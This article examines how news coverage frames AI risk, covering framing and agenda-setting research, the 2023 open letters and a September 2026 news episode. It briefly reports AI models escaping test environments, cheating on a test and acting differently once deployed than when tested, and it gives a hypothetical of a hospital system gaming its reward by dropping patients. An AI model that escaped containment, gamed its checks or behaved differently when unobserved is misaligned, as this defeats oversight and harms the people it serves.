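# AI risk in the news: how coverage frames it, how the public comes to understand it, and how organisations try to help

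## The dispute over AI risk and the part news plays in it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will harm people. The term covers faults in products that millions of people already use, crimes that AI makes easier and, in the most extreme cases, systems that escape human control or cause human extinction. Researchers, companies, governments and campaigners disagree about how likely these dangers are and which need attention first. Hardly anyone outside the field can check the claims directly, so most people who follow the dispute do so through the news.

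### The kinds of risk

Present harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, fraud, lost jobs or harm to children. One widely reported case is the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, which news reports in August 2025 linked to his conversations with a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI, uses the case as an example of a harm that any parent can picture.

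Misuse means using a working AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, a person without scientific training might ask a chatbot for laboratory instructions for making a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice in this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

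Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For example, a system might behave well while its developers test it, behave differently after release, and by then run on so many computers that nobody can shut it down. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which gives the early part of this scenario some basis in observation.

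Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In one scenario that Trippenbach and colleagues mention, AI systems far more capable than people pursue enormous projects of their own and outcompete humanity. The term describes how bad the outcome is, whatever its cause, so the catastrophe could come from misuse or from loss of control. Misuse also overlaps with present harms, as when a fraudster uses AI to write scam messages.

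Specialists disagree partly because the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have solid data on harms from AI-generated media but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers from future systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly reports that evidence on catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from tests of what systems can do and from expert judgement. Even on jobs, where changes have begun, some economists expect new work to replace the old while others foresee much lower employment and wages.

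Better evidence would not settle the whole dispute, because specialists who agree on the odds can still disagree about urgency. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, from research published before December 2025, that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Readers may take that as a reason either to wait or to hurry. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

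### How the subject reached the front pages

Three events in 2023 turned a specialist argument into general news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or one day outnumber and replace people, and they proposed auditing, legal liability and watermarks for synthetic media. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Fortune (2023) opened its report of 29 March with two of them, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

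Other researchers objected within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were also dismayed by the letter's favourable press coverage. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have. The letter did include passages on propaganda and watermarking, so their charge that it dealt with none of the current harms goes too far. They also endorsed its watermarking proposal, which suggests the two sides disagreed less about remedies than their language implies.

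The second event came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open discussion. The sentence does not explain how AI might kill everyone, so reporters who wanted an explanation had to look elsewhere.

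Editors also had to choose whom to credit with the warning. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed it to "Top AI Scientists" and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself makes a weaker claim, mentioning nuclear war only as another priority. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, attributed the same statement to executives. Both descriptions were accurate, because scientists and executives had signed, but the choice could affect whether readers trusted the warning as expert judgement or asked why the people giving it were still building AI.

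In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists bias, privacy and fairness alongside deliberate misuse and "issues of control". The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and accepted that harm could be "catastrophic", but they did not use the word "extinction". Campaigners later returned to stronger language. By the Future of Life Institute's count, 134,015 people have signed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and further warnings followed in September 2026.

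### What a news story does with an event

The two headlines of May 2023 differ in what scholars of journalism call the frame, the angle of a story, which makes some causes, culprits and remedies prominent and leaves others out. The standard account, *Framing* by the political scientist Robert Entman (1993), lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence may do several of these, and a text need not do all four.

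Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to clean a stained bath. The chatbot recommends mixing two household products that together give off a poisonous gas, and she spends two nights in hospital. Three reporters cover the story. The first, a business reporter, opens with the company's falling share price and quotes an investor and a rival. The second opens by saying that a machine has just poisoned a human being, and asks a campaigner what the next, more powerful one will do. The third treats the chatbot as a faulty product, and finds out what tests the company ran before the launch and which regulator, if any, could have demanded more.

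| Version | Problem | Cause and culprit | Remedy | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company story | A firm has lost its customers' trust | Managers rushed the launch to beat a competitor | An apology, a software fix, perhaps a new chief executive | Whether rival products have the same fault |
| Sign of doom | People are losing command of their machines | Developers build systems that they do not understand | A halt to more powerful systems | The ordinary checks that might have caught this error |
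| Failure of product safety | A defective product has injured a customer | The company tested too little and no rule required more | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, legal liability | Whether more capable systems could fail in worse ways |

Every fact in all three stories could be correct. Entman wrote of reporting in general that journalists can follow the rules of objectivity and still leave most readers with one dominant interpretation, which a stray opposing fact further down does little to change. A reader of the company story has no particular reason to write to a member of parliament. Readers of the other two stories do, but they would ask for very different laws from each other.

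Entman's best-known illustration of framing's effect on people is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. When the researchers described the options by lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When they described the same options by deaths, so that the certain programme meant 400 dead, 22% chose it. However, the researchers changed only the wording, whereas rival news stories usually contain different facts. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it has influenced anybody, since readers bring their own beliefs.

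News may also influence which issues people think about, whatever angle it takes. This effect is called agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, to name the main problems the government should deal with. Over the same weeks, they sorted the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that served the town. The emphasis these outlets gave to each issue in their major items closely matched the voters' emphasis, with a correlation of 0.967 out of a possible 1.

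McCombs and Shaw did not regard this as proof. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and had not tracked whether individuals changed their opinions after seeing a story. A war or a riot could also push an issue up both lists. They did test one rival explanation, that voters notice only news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about the party they favoured.

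Agenda-setting affects salience, which is how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them. (Entman uses the same word for the prominence of a detail within a text.) Salience differs from worry, since somebody may think AI dangerous and still rank it well below rents and hospital waiting lists when deciding how to vote. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research suggesting that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests largely settle the policy among themselves. If the three stories about the chatbot all ran on the same morning, they might together raise the salience of AI, even though their readers came away with incompatible ideas of what had gone wrong.

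### Two complaints about the coverage

Critics say that news about AI risk is polarised. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, complained of "two distinct, yet superficial, camps" in mainstream discussion. In *AI and the power of narratives*, written for the charity, Ibison describes one camp as claiming that AI will save the world and the other as claiming that AI will end it, and argues that such headlines leave people afraid and powerless. This is an informed reader's observation and is not based on a count of articles. The division it describes also differs from the quarrel of 2023, in which both sides thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about which dangers deserved attention.

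The complaint that coverage is polarised can be tested if it means that most stories about AI risk present two extreme positions as the only choices and omit, or barely mention, the positions in between. Researchers can check this by drawing a fair sample of stories and recording which views the reporters quote and how much room each gets. If most stories carry intermediate views, or no extreme ones, the complaint is false. The complaint could well fail this test. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found mostly cautious coverage that dwelt more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures, though three elite newspapers do not represent television or the popular press.

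The word is also used more loosely for political division between outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) shows that the AI risks American outlets report vary with their political leaning. This pattern alone does not meet the definition, because left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers can stress different risks and still both be moderate about them.

The other complaint, that coverage is abstract, also has more than one meaning. Trippenbach and colleagues call the danger of runaway AI abstract because nobody has lived through anything like it, which makes it hard for people to relate it to themselves. Reporters can only do so much about that. The criticism of journalism is narrower. In this sense, coverage is abstract if most reports that mention a risk don't explain what a system or its user would do, who would suffer and by what steps. Betts, in a thesis seminar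 on news about AI's risks and benefits, uses the term explanatory depth for how fully a report explains this. Coders can grade articles for it, and the complaint is wrong if most articles that raise a risk also explain it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the chatbot's release in November 2022. The share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Mentions of "AI risks" with no further explanation also became more frequent, though this finding is based on the researchers' reading of the texts, not a count.

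The two faults can occur separately. A report may quote a full range of experts without any of them explaining the risk, while a one-sided polemic may explain, step by step, how work in a laboratory could lead to a catastrophe.

Polarised coverage is also different from a polarised public, in which people gather in two opposed camps with few in the middle. *Politicizing the Medium and the Message*, an American thesis on divisive issues in general, draws on more than 10 million news reports from 131 outlets to measure features such as choice of sources, emotional tone and level of abstraction. Such measurements describe only what outlets publish. Researchers have to survey people to learn whether the public has divided, and surveys on AI so far do not suggest two neat camps. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from the United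 States and Britain and found that opinion may lean towards concern, but that many respondents express positive and negative feelings about AI at the same time.

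## How coverage sorts the debate into opposing camps

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Within a week some outlets were presenting the argument that followed as a war between "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who want companies to build it as fast as possible. Critics who call coverage polarised mean stories like these. The episode shows how such stories come about, but finding out how common they are requires counting many articles.

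### Five days in September

Coxon's posts followed a summer of alarming news about AI. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic had called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work. In July OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken out of their closed environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Late that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that companies might have to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help set the pace of development.

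Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), cites that exchange as a sign of how little journalists challenged the claim. Also on 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to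 pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the internet, according to another AP report, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He wanted leading companies to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and the American government to let rivals agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. He also wanted democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Altman quickly accepted the proposal on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

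These early reports did not divide the debate into two camps. AFP's story of 12 September quotes nobody who doubts the danger. AP's report on Coxon mentions unnamed sceptics who think companies talk up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful, then gives Coxon's denial that his warning was a "marketing stunt". It quotes a senator and a United Nations official but no AI researcher from outside the two companies. A few agency stories are not a fair sample, but the fault in these is that they quote too few independent sources.

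### Whom the line-ups left out

On 15 September, AFP published a guide to the people in the debate, which ran in South Africa as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps", with "a cautious middle" between them. Its doomers included Amodei, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Its "accelerationists" included the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Its cautious middle consisted of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

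The 13 people AFP named are all men, and almost all build, finance or study AI. AFP did not include the researchers who objected to the pause letter in 2023 because of present harms, or anyone who speaks for workers, parents or regulators. It mentioned in passing the opposition to data centres across the United States but identified none of the opponents.

The guide also confuses how likely a catastrophe is with how fast companies should build AI. It classes Amodei as a doomer, although three days earlier AFP had quoted him saying that Anthropic had "sought a middle way" between building too fast and not building at all. It groups him, the head of a leading AI company, with a man who expects such companies to kill everyone. It classes LeCun as an accelerationist because he thinks the danger of extinction is overblown, but a person can believe that and still want strict rules on AI.

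The AI critic Gary Marcus holds a view that fits neither camp. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks, but that people need not fear extinction by 2030. The table compares his view with four others.

| Who | View of extinction | Main worry | Place in AFP's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A sufficiently powerful AI would cause it | That somebody will build such an AI | Doomer |
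| Dario Amodei | A serious risk that slower development could reduce | AI that improves itself faster than people can control it | Doomer |
| Marc Andreessen and his allies | The creed of a doomsday "cult" | Regulation that holds back progress | Accelerationist |
| Gary Marcus | Not a realistic prospect by 2030 | Harms that AI causes already | Absent |
| Timnit Gebru, a signatory of the 2023 reply to the pause letter | A concern that rests on imaginary machines | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power | Absent |

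Some journalists rejected the division into opposing camps. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) wrote that the dispute "is not a clash between two opposing sides". The picture above her article shows Gebru, the researcher Fei-Fei Li and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon alongside Amodei, Sacks and Hinton. Bannon is hard to place on a scale from pessimism to optimism about AI. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen first gave the guide as a talk to new AI journalists, and discloses that a funder of his employer is "a major player in this story".

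Other writers divide the debate differently. A forum essay, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts people into boosters, doomers and "realists". Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing extremely quickly and may soon match human abilities in general, while realists doubt it. On that question Amodei and Andreessen are on the same side. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas examine the older division between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which the 2023 letter brought to wider notice, and describe the two as overlapping communities. No single division is the correct one, because each depends on which question its author thinks most important. But a reader who has seen only AFP's version would not know that the debate can be divided in other ways.

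### What each camp argues

People who want a slowdown point out that companies now use AI to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that this process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Coxon expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources". People in this camp argue that no company can safely stop alone, because a less careful rival would take its place, so a slowdown has to bind everyone. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, described researchers who feel trapped by this problem. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

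Accelerationists regard technological progress as inevitable and fundamentally good for society. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules as large ones can. Such rules may therefore protect large companies from competition. The camps partly agree that delay can also do harm. Amodei himself says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

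Amodei and Andreessen disagree about which mistake would be worse. A slowdown would postpone cures for diseases if Amodei is wrong, while there may be no chance to correct the error if Andreessen is wrong. The expected loss in either case depends on how likely each outcome is, and specialists lack solid data on that.

### Whether talk of extinction is marketing

Many commentators responded to the September warnings by questioning the motive behind them. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues that insiders who speak of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and its need for investment. Serazio (2026) takes a similar view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the practice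 "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that shows off a technology's power. Accelerationists also suspect a commercial motive, but they claim that the doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

Ball thinks the industry has long set the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. His argument does not depend on deceit. The myth has worked so well, he writes, that these men now seem to believe it themselves. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) criticises the portrayal of AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary, whether or not the industry's claims are accurate. He argues that this hype does damage by concentrating money and power in the industry, and that teaching people to spot false claims will not stop it. He recommends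 undermining the legitimacy of those who spread it and organising to pursue other uses of AI.

The commercial motive certainly exists. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could reach many hundreds of billions of dollars. Warning that AI might end the world also implies that it is powerful, which can make it more attractive to investors.

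The theory fits some people who issue warnings much better than others. Coxon gave up his job and attacked two companies by name. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same danger, in 2014, years before companies were selling chatbots. Jones also overstates his case when he writes that loss of control has never happened, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems. OpenAI said its model had gone to "extreme lengths" to cheat on a narrow test, and some researchers thought that calling it "rogue" made it sound too human. The incident is evidence that control can fail, but it was far less serious than the extinction some people warn about.

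A warning can be sincere, profitable and correct at once, so the motive behind it does not show whether it is true. Reporters can check whether Amodei's company accepts measures that could hurt it, though not what he believes. His proposals are mixed on this point. Outside evaluators with desks and access badges might find things that embarrass Anthropic, whereas a waiver from competition law would let the largest firms write the standards together. Jacobin also contends that the extinction story distracts people from damage AI is doing now, but this is a claim about audiences and needs its own evidence.

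### Why the camps form

Reporters who want balance often look for the two people who disagree most clearly. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) sums up the debate by contrasting Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Huang, who calls the idea nonsense. The contrast is accurate and easy to follow, but it makes estimates of risk look like fixed beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely, and neither "doomer" nor "booster" conveys that.

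News also favours people over arguments. Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had made the same claims for years. But the argument had been around since 2014, while the resignation was a new event, with a young insider who accused his employers and could be interviewed. Once reporters have told the story through people, the obvious way to continue it is to find their opponents, as AFP did in its guide to "who's who in the AI wars".

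The way news travels strengthens the effect. Coxon, Sanders, Altman and Musk all made their statements on X, where short, stark sentences are easier to repeat than careful qualifications. Headlines may then drop the qualification, as in The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The headline left out "earnestly believe", which turned a statement about his colleagues' beliefs into a forecast.

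The Straits Times, eNCA, Fortune, ABC News and The National all ran news agency copy, so one journalist's choice of camps could reach readers on several continents. Euronews published its own version of the camps in at least a dozen languages besides English. In Portuguese it set "sceptics" against "enthusiasts", which is confusing because English speakers in this debate generally use "sceptic" for someone who doubts the danger.

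Company leaders complicate matters because they are both the source and the subject of the story. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) presented the speed of progress as a warning sign, but the expert making that judgement was also head of a company that produces the progress. Such people know things that outsiders do not. Marcus suggests separating what a source has witnessed from what he is guessing, and complains that the media too rarely do so. Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but he had no comparable authority on whether humanity would survive the decade. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, similarly objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Some journalists also had doubts. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short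 on answers", and On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) devoted a radio programme to the subject.

Reporters still have good reason to cover the conflict, because it is real. Voters need to know that Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that donate to American lawmakers who promote the growth of AI, and that Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending. If a reporter quoted only moderate academics, readers would have trouble understanding why Sanders wanted a pause and why the White House did not. AFP's guide explains some of the conflict well. It states that accelerationists make their fortunes from AI and that critics call Amodei a hypocrite for building what he fears. Readers are worse off for such coverage only if they assume that the people in the conflict represent the full range of opinion.

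### What researchers found when they counted

The largest of these counts covers news from before the September warnings. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a news database and found more than 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned AI. They kept only articles that came from national outlets with a rating for political leaning and were free to read, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o, a language model, picked out the articles that described a harmful effect of AI and summarised each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand to build a set of categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

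Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm. Legal and rights-related harms, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, ahead only of environmental risks at 1.86%. One article could count in several categories. Coverage from Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risks most often, at 9.0%, and coverage from Africa least often. Outlets on the right mentioned them somewhat more than outlets on the left, at 9.1% and 6.8%. In Oceania the figure for right-wing outlets was 23.1%, though the sample contained few articles from them.

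GPT-4o made many mistakes in sorting, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples they had identified by hand. Even if it missed 30% of the examples of existential risk, the most this threshold allows, the true share would be only about 10%. The sample also leaves out Latin America, paywalled newspapers and everything not in English.

The same researchers looked more closely at politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which draws on the same database and period but covers six countries. The emphasis differed by country. For example, 44.6% of South African articles that reported harm dealt with socioeconomic and environmental risks, compared with 25.1% in Israel. British and Australian outlets gave more room than American ones to malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Within the United States, the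 researchers compared 7,893 articles by the political leaning of the outlet:

| Risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-wing and right-wing outlets differed more sharply in content than the percentages show. In coverage of discrimination, some left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms turned down applicants of colour, while some right-wing outlets complained that chatbots favoured "leftists". On the safety of AI systems, the left wrote about weak safeguards and the right about human extinction. The researchers reasonably see "signs of polarization" here, but the division is the familiar one between American parties, not one between doomers and boosters. The examples come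 from reading selected articles, not from a count of politicised language. Right-wing outlets also published only 5.8% of the American sample, while centre-left outlets published more than half.

Neither study recorded whether articles set two extremes against each other, so neither directly tests the charge of polarisation, but their figures limit how far it can be true. A story about AI saving or ending the world has to mention the end of the world, and at most about one in ten of the articles on harm did. Articles found to mention an existential risk made up less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. The format that critics object to was therefore rare in this sample, up to October 2024. The figures don't show how common it was in September 2026, when extinction was itself in the news.

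Most of the AI articles in both samples did not report any harm. About 38% did in the 27-country sample, and about 40% in the six-country sample. The researchers did not measure tone, so the other articles may not have been favourable.

Industry may have had a lot to do with that. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied British coverage for the Reuters Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Their paper, *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. It also found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed bias and privacy. This political difference is less clear in later work. Roe and Perkins examined headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023 and found no evidence of strong polarisation, according to the review of earlier research in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*.

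Allaham and colleagues did not record whom reporters quoted, so their figures cannot show whether industry sources still dominate. The September stories are consistent with that. Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Altman warned of danger or spoke of slowing down, while Huang called the idea of extinction nonsense, but all five were working for companies in the AI business, or had just left one, when reporters quoted them.

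## Why many reports name a risk without explaining it

There is better evidence that coverage is abstract than that it is polarised. The most direct evidence comes from a master's thesis on New Zealand, *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*. Betts took 246 news articles about AI from 2025 and graded each reference to a risk by how fully it explained the risk. In 42.6% of the references, reporters only named the risk. They defined it in 28.7% and explained how it arises in the other 28.7%.

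### One risk at three depths

Betts's grades use terms from Rowan's 1988 theory of explanatory writing, which Swain and Hobson (2015) set out in *Science Explanations in News Coverage of the First Stem Cell Controversy*. "Informatory" writing mentions things that the writer assumes readers already know. "Elucidating" writing defines an unfamiliar term. "Quasi-scientific" writing helps readers picture a process and how its steps fit together, and the term does not imply bogus science.

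Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital has bought an AI system to manage its waiting list. Near the end, the reporter mentions misalignment, the risk that a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The passage could take any of these forms:

| Depth | What the newspaper might print | Share of risk references in Betts's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk (informatory) | Critics also warn of misalignment. | 42.6% |
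| Defines the risk (elucidating) | Critics also warn of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. | 28.7% |
| Explains the mechanism (quasi-scientific) | Critics also warn of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The company trained the system by rewarding it each time the waiting list got shorter. Treating patients shortens the list, but so does striking off anyone who misses a phone call. The system may learn to strike people off because that is quicker, and managers who watch only the length of the list would think it was working. | 28.7% |

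Someone who reads only that critics warn of misalignment might take it for an ordinary software bug. Readers who see the definition can rule that out, but they still do not know why a hospital's computer would have a goal that nobody chose, and some may picture a machine with a will of its own. Readers of the full explanation learn that the fault came from what the company rewarded, and that the victims are patients dropped from the list. They can then ask the hospital whether anybody checks why names disappear.

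Even the full explanation covers only a modest harm. A reporter would need several more steps to explain how misalignment might lead to extinction, and specialists dispute those steps.

### What the New Zealand articles covered

Betts took the articles from national and local newspapers, public radio, news websites and two Māori outlets. She classified the risks using the MIT domain taxonomy, a list of seven broad areas and 24 narrower risks that researchers compiled from 56 earlier classifications. She added four risks, including threats to Māori control over Māori data.

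Most of the articles mentioned both risks and benefits, but more were positive about AI than negative. Some passages presented a risk as unlikely or unimportant, and Betts labelled these references "negated". In a favourable story, a risk may appear only as a brief caveat, which gives the reporter little reason to explain it.

Reporters often raised job losses and failures of governance but seldom raised bias, misalignment or the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to Glean Report's *A snapshot of New Zealand news media reporting on AI*, an announcement of a seminar Betts gave in May 2026. Academics or the public pay a lot of attention to all three of these neglected risks. Reporters also left out some connections between risks and benefits. For example, they rarely linked personalisation to manipulation, although fraudsters can tailor their lies using the same data that shops use to personalise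 offers.

71.3% of the references did not explain how the risk would come about. This supports the complaint but does not prove that most articles failed to explain the risks they raised. If a reporter explains a risk once and then names it twice more, the article contains one explained reference and two unexplained ones, but anyone who reads all of it gets the explanation. Some risks also need less explaining. Most people know what losing a job means, though they may not know how AI would cause it.

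Reporters leave other scientific subjects unexplained too. Swain and Hobson examined 343 stories about stem cells that American newspapers, magazines and broadcasters' websites published between 1994 and 2001. Only 39% contained any scientific explanation, and two-thirds of the explanations were simple definitions. In Betts's sample, half of the references that went beyond naming an AI risk explained its mechanism. The two studies counted different things, so the comparison does not show that AI reporters did better, but there is no sign that they did worse. Climate reporters have a similar record. *The urgent need for journalists to communicate basic climate facts* (2019) describes a search for five basic facts in New York Times climate articles from 1980 to 2018. With one exception, the facts hardly ever appeared.

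New Zealand is a small country with few large news organisations, so its pattern may not hold elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* used the same taxonomy for six other countries but did not measure depth of coverage. The share of articles on harm that featured discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel, so bias may be less neglected in those countries. The comparison is rough because that category combines bias with offensive material.

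### Before and after ChatGPT

Older evidence from larger countries also points to vague reporting. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The articles date from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch.

The researchers used software that labels "semantic frames", a linguistics term for the standard situations that words bring to mind. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and a topic. These frames are much narrower than the frame of a news story. One label applied to sentences that mentioned a danger, whether or not they identified who or what was in danger. Another applied only to sentences that identified what was at risk. After the launch, the first label's share rose by 87% and the second's by 39%, which hints that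 reporters were writing more about danger in general.

Two of the researchers then sorted 400 sentences about danger by hand, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that the share describing very broad or unspecified threats from AI had risen from 13% to 28%, and the other that it had risen from 16% to 30.5%. Sentences about particular dangers, such as fraud and abuse, also became more common, so reporters were not simply getting vaguer. The researchers looked only at sentences that mentioned AI by name, so they may have missed explanations in the sentences that followed.

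Reporters' inexperience may explain part of the change. The sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the earlier period. Many of the reporters who took up the subject after the launch must have been new to it, and they may have become more precise since.

### Knowing enough to ask

To find out why reporters explained so little, Betts interviewed eight New Zealand journalists who had covered high-risk uses of AI. She counted uses as high-risk if European law classes them that way or if they affect national sovereignty or the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown. Most of the journalists had begun covering AI because it came up in their usual subjects, and they reported on it as they would on anything else. They tried to simplify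 technical material and focus on the big picture, and they explained a mechanism only if the story depended on it.

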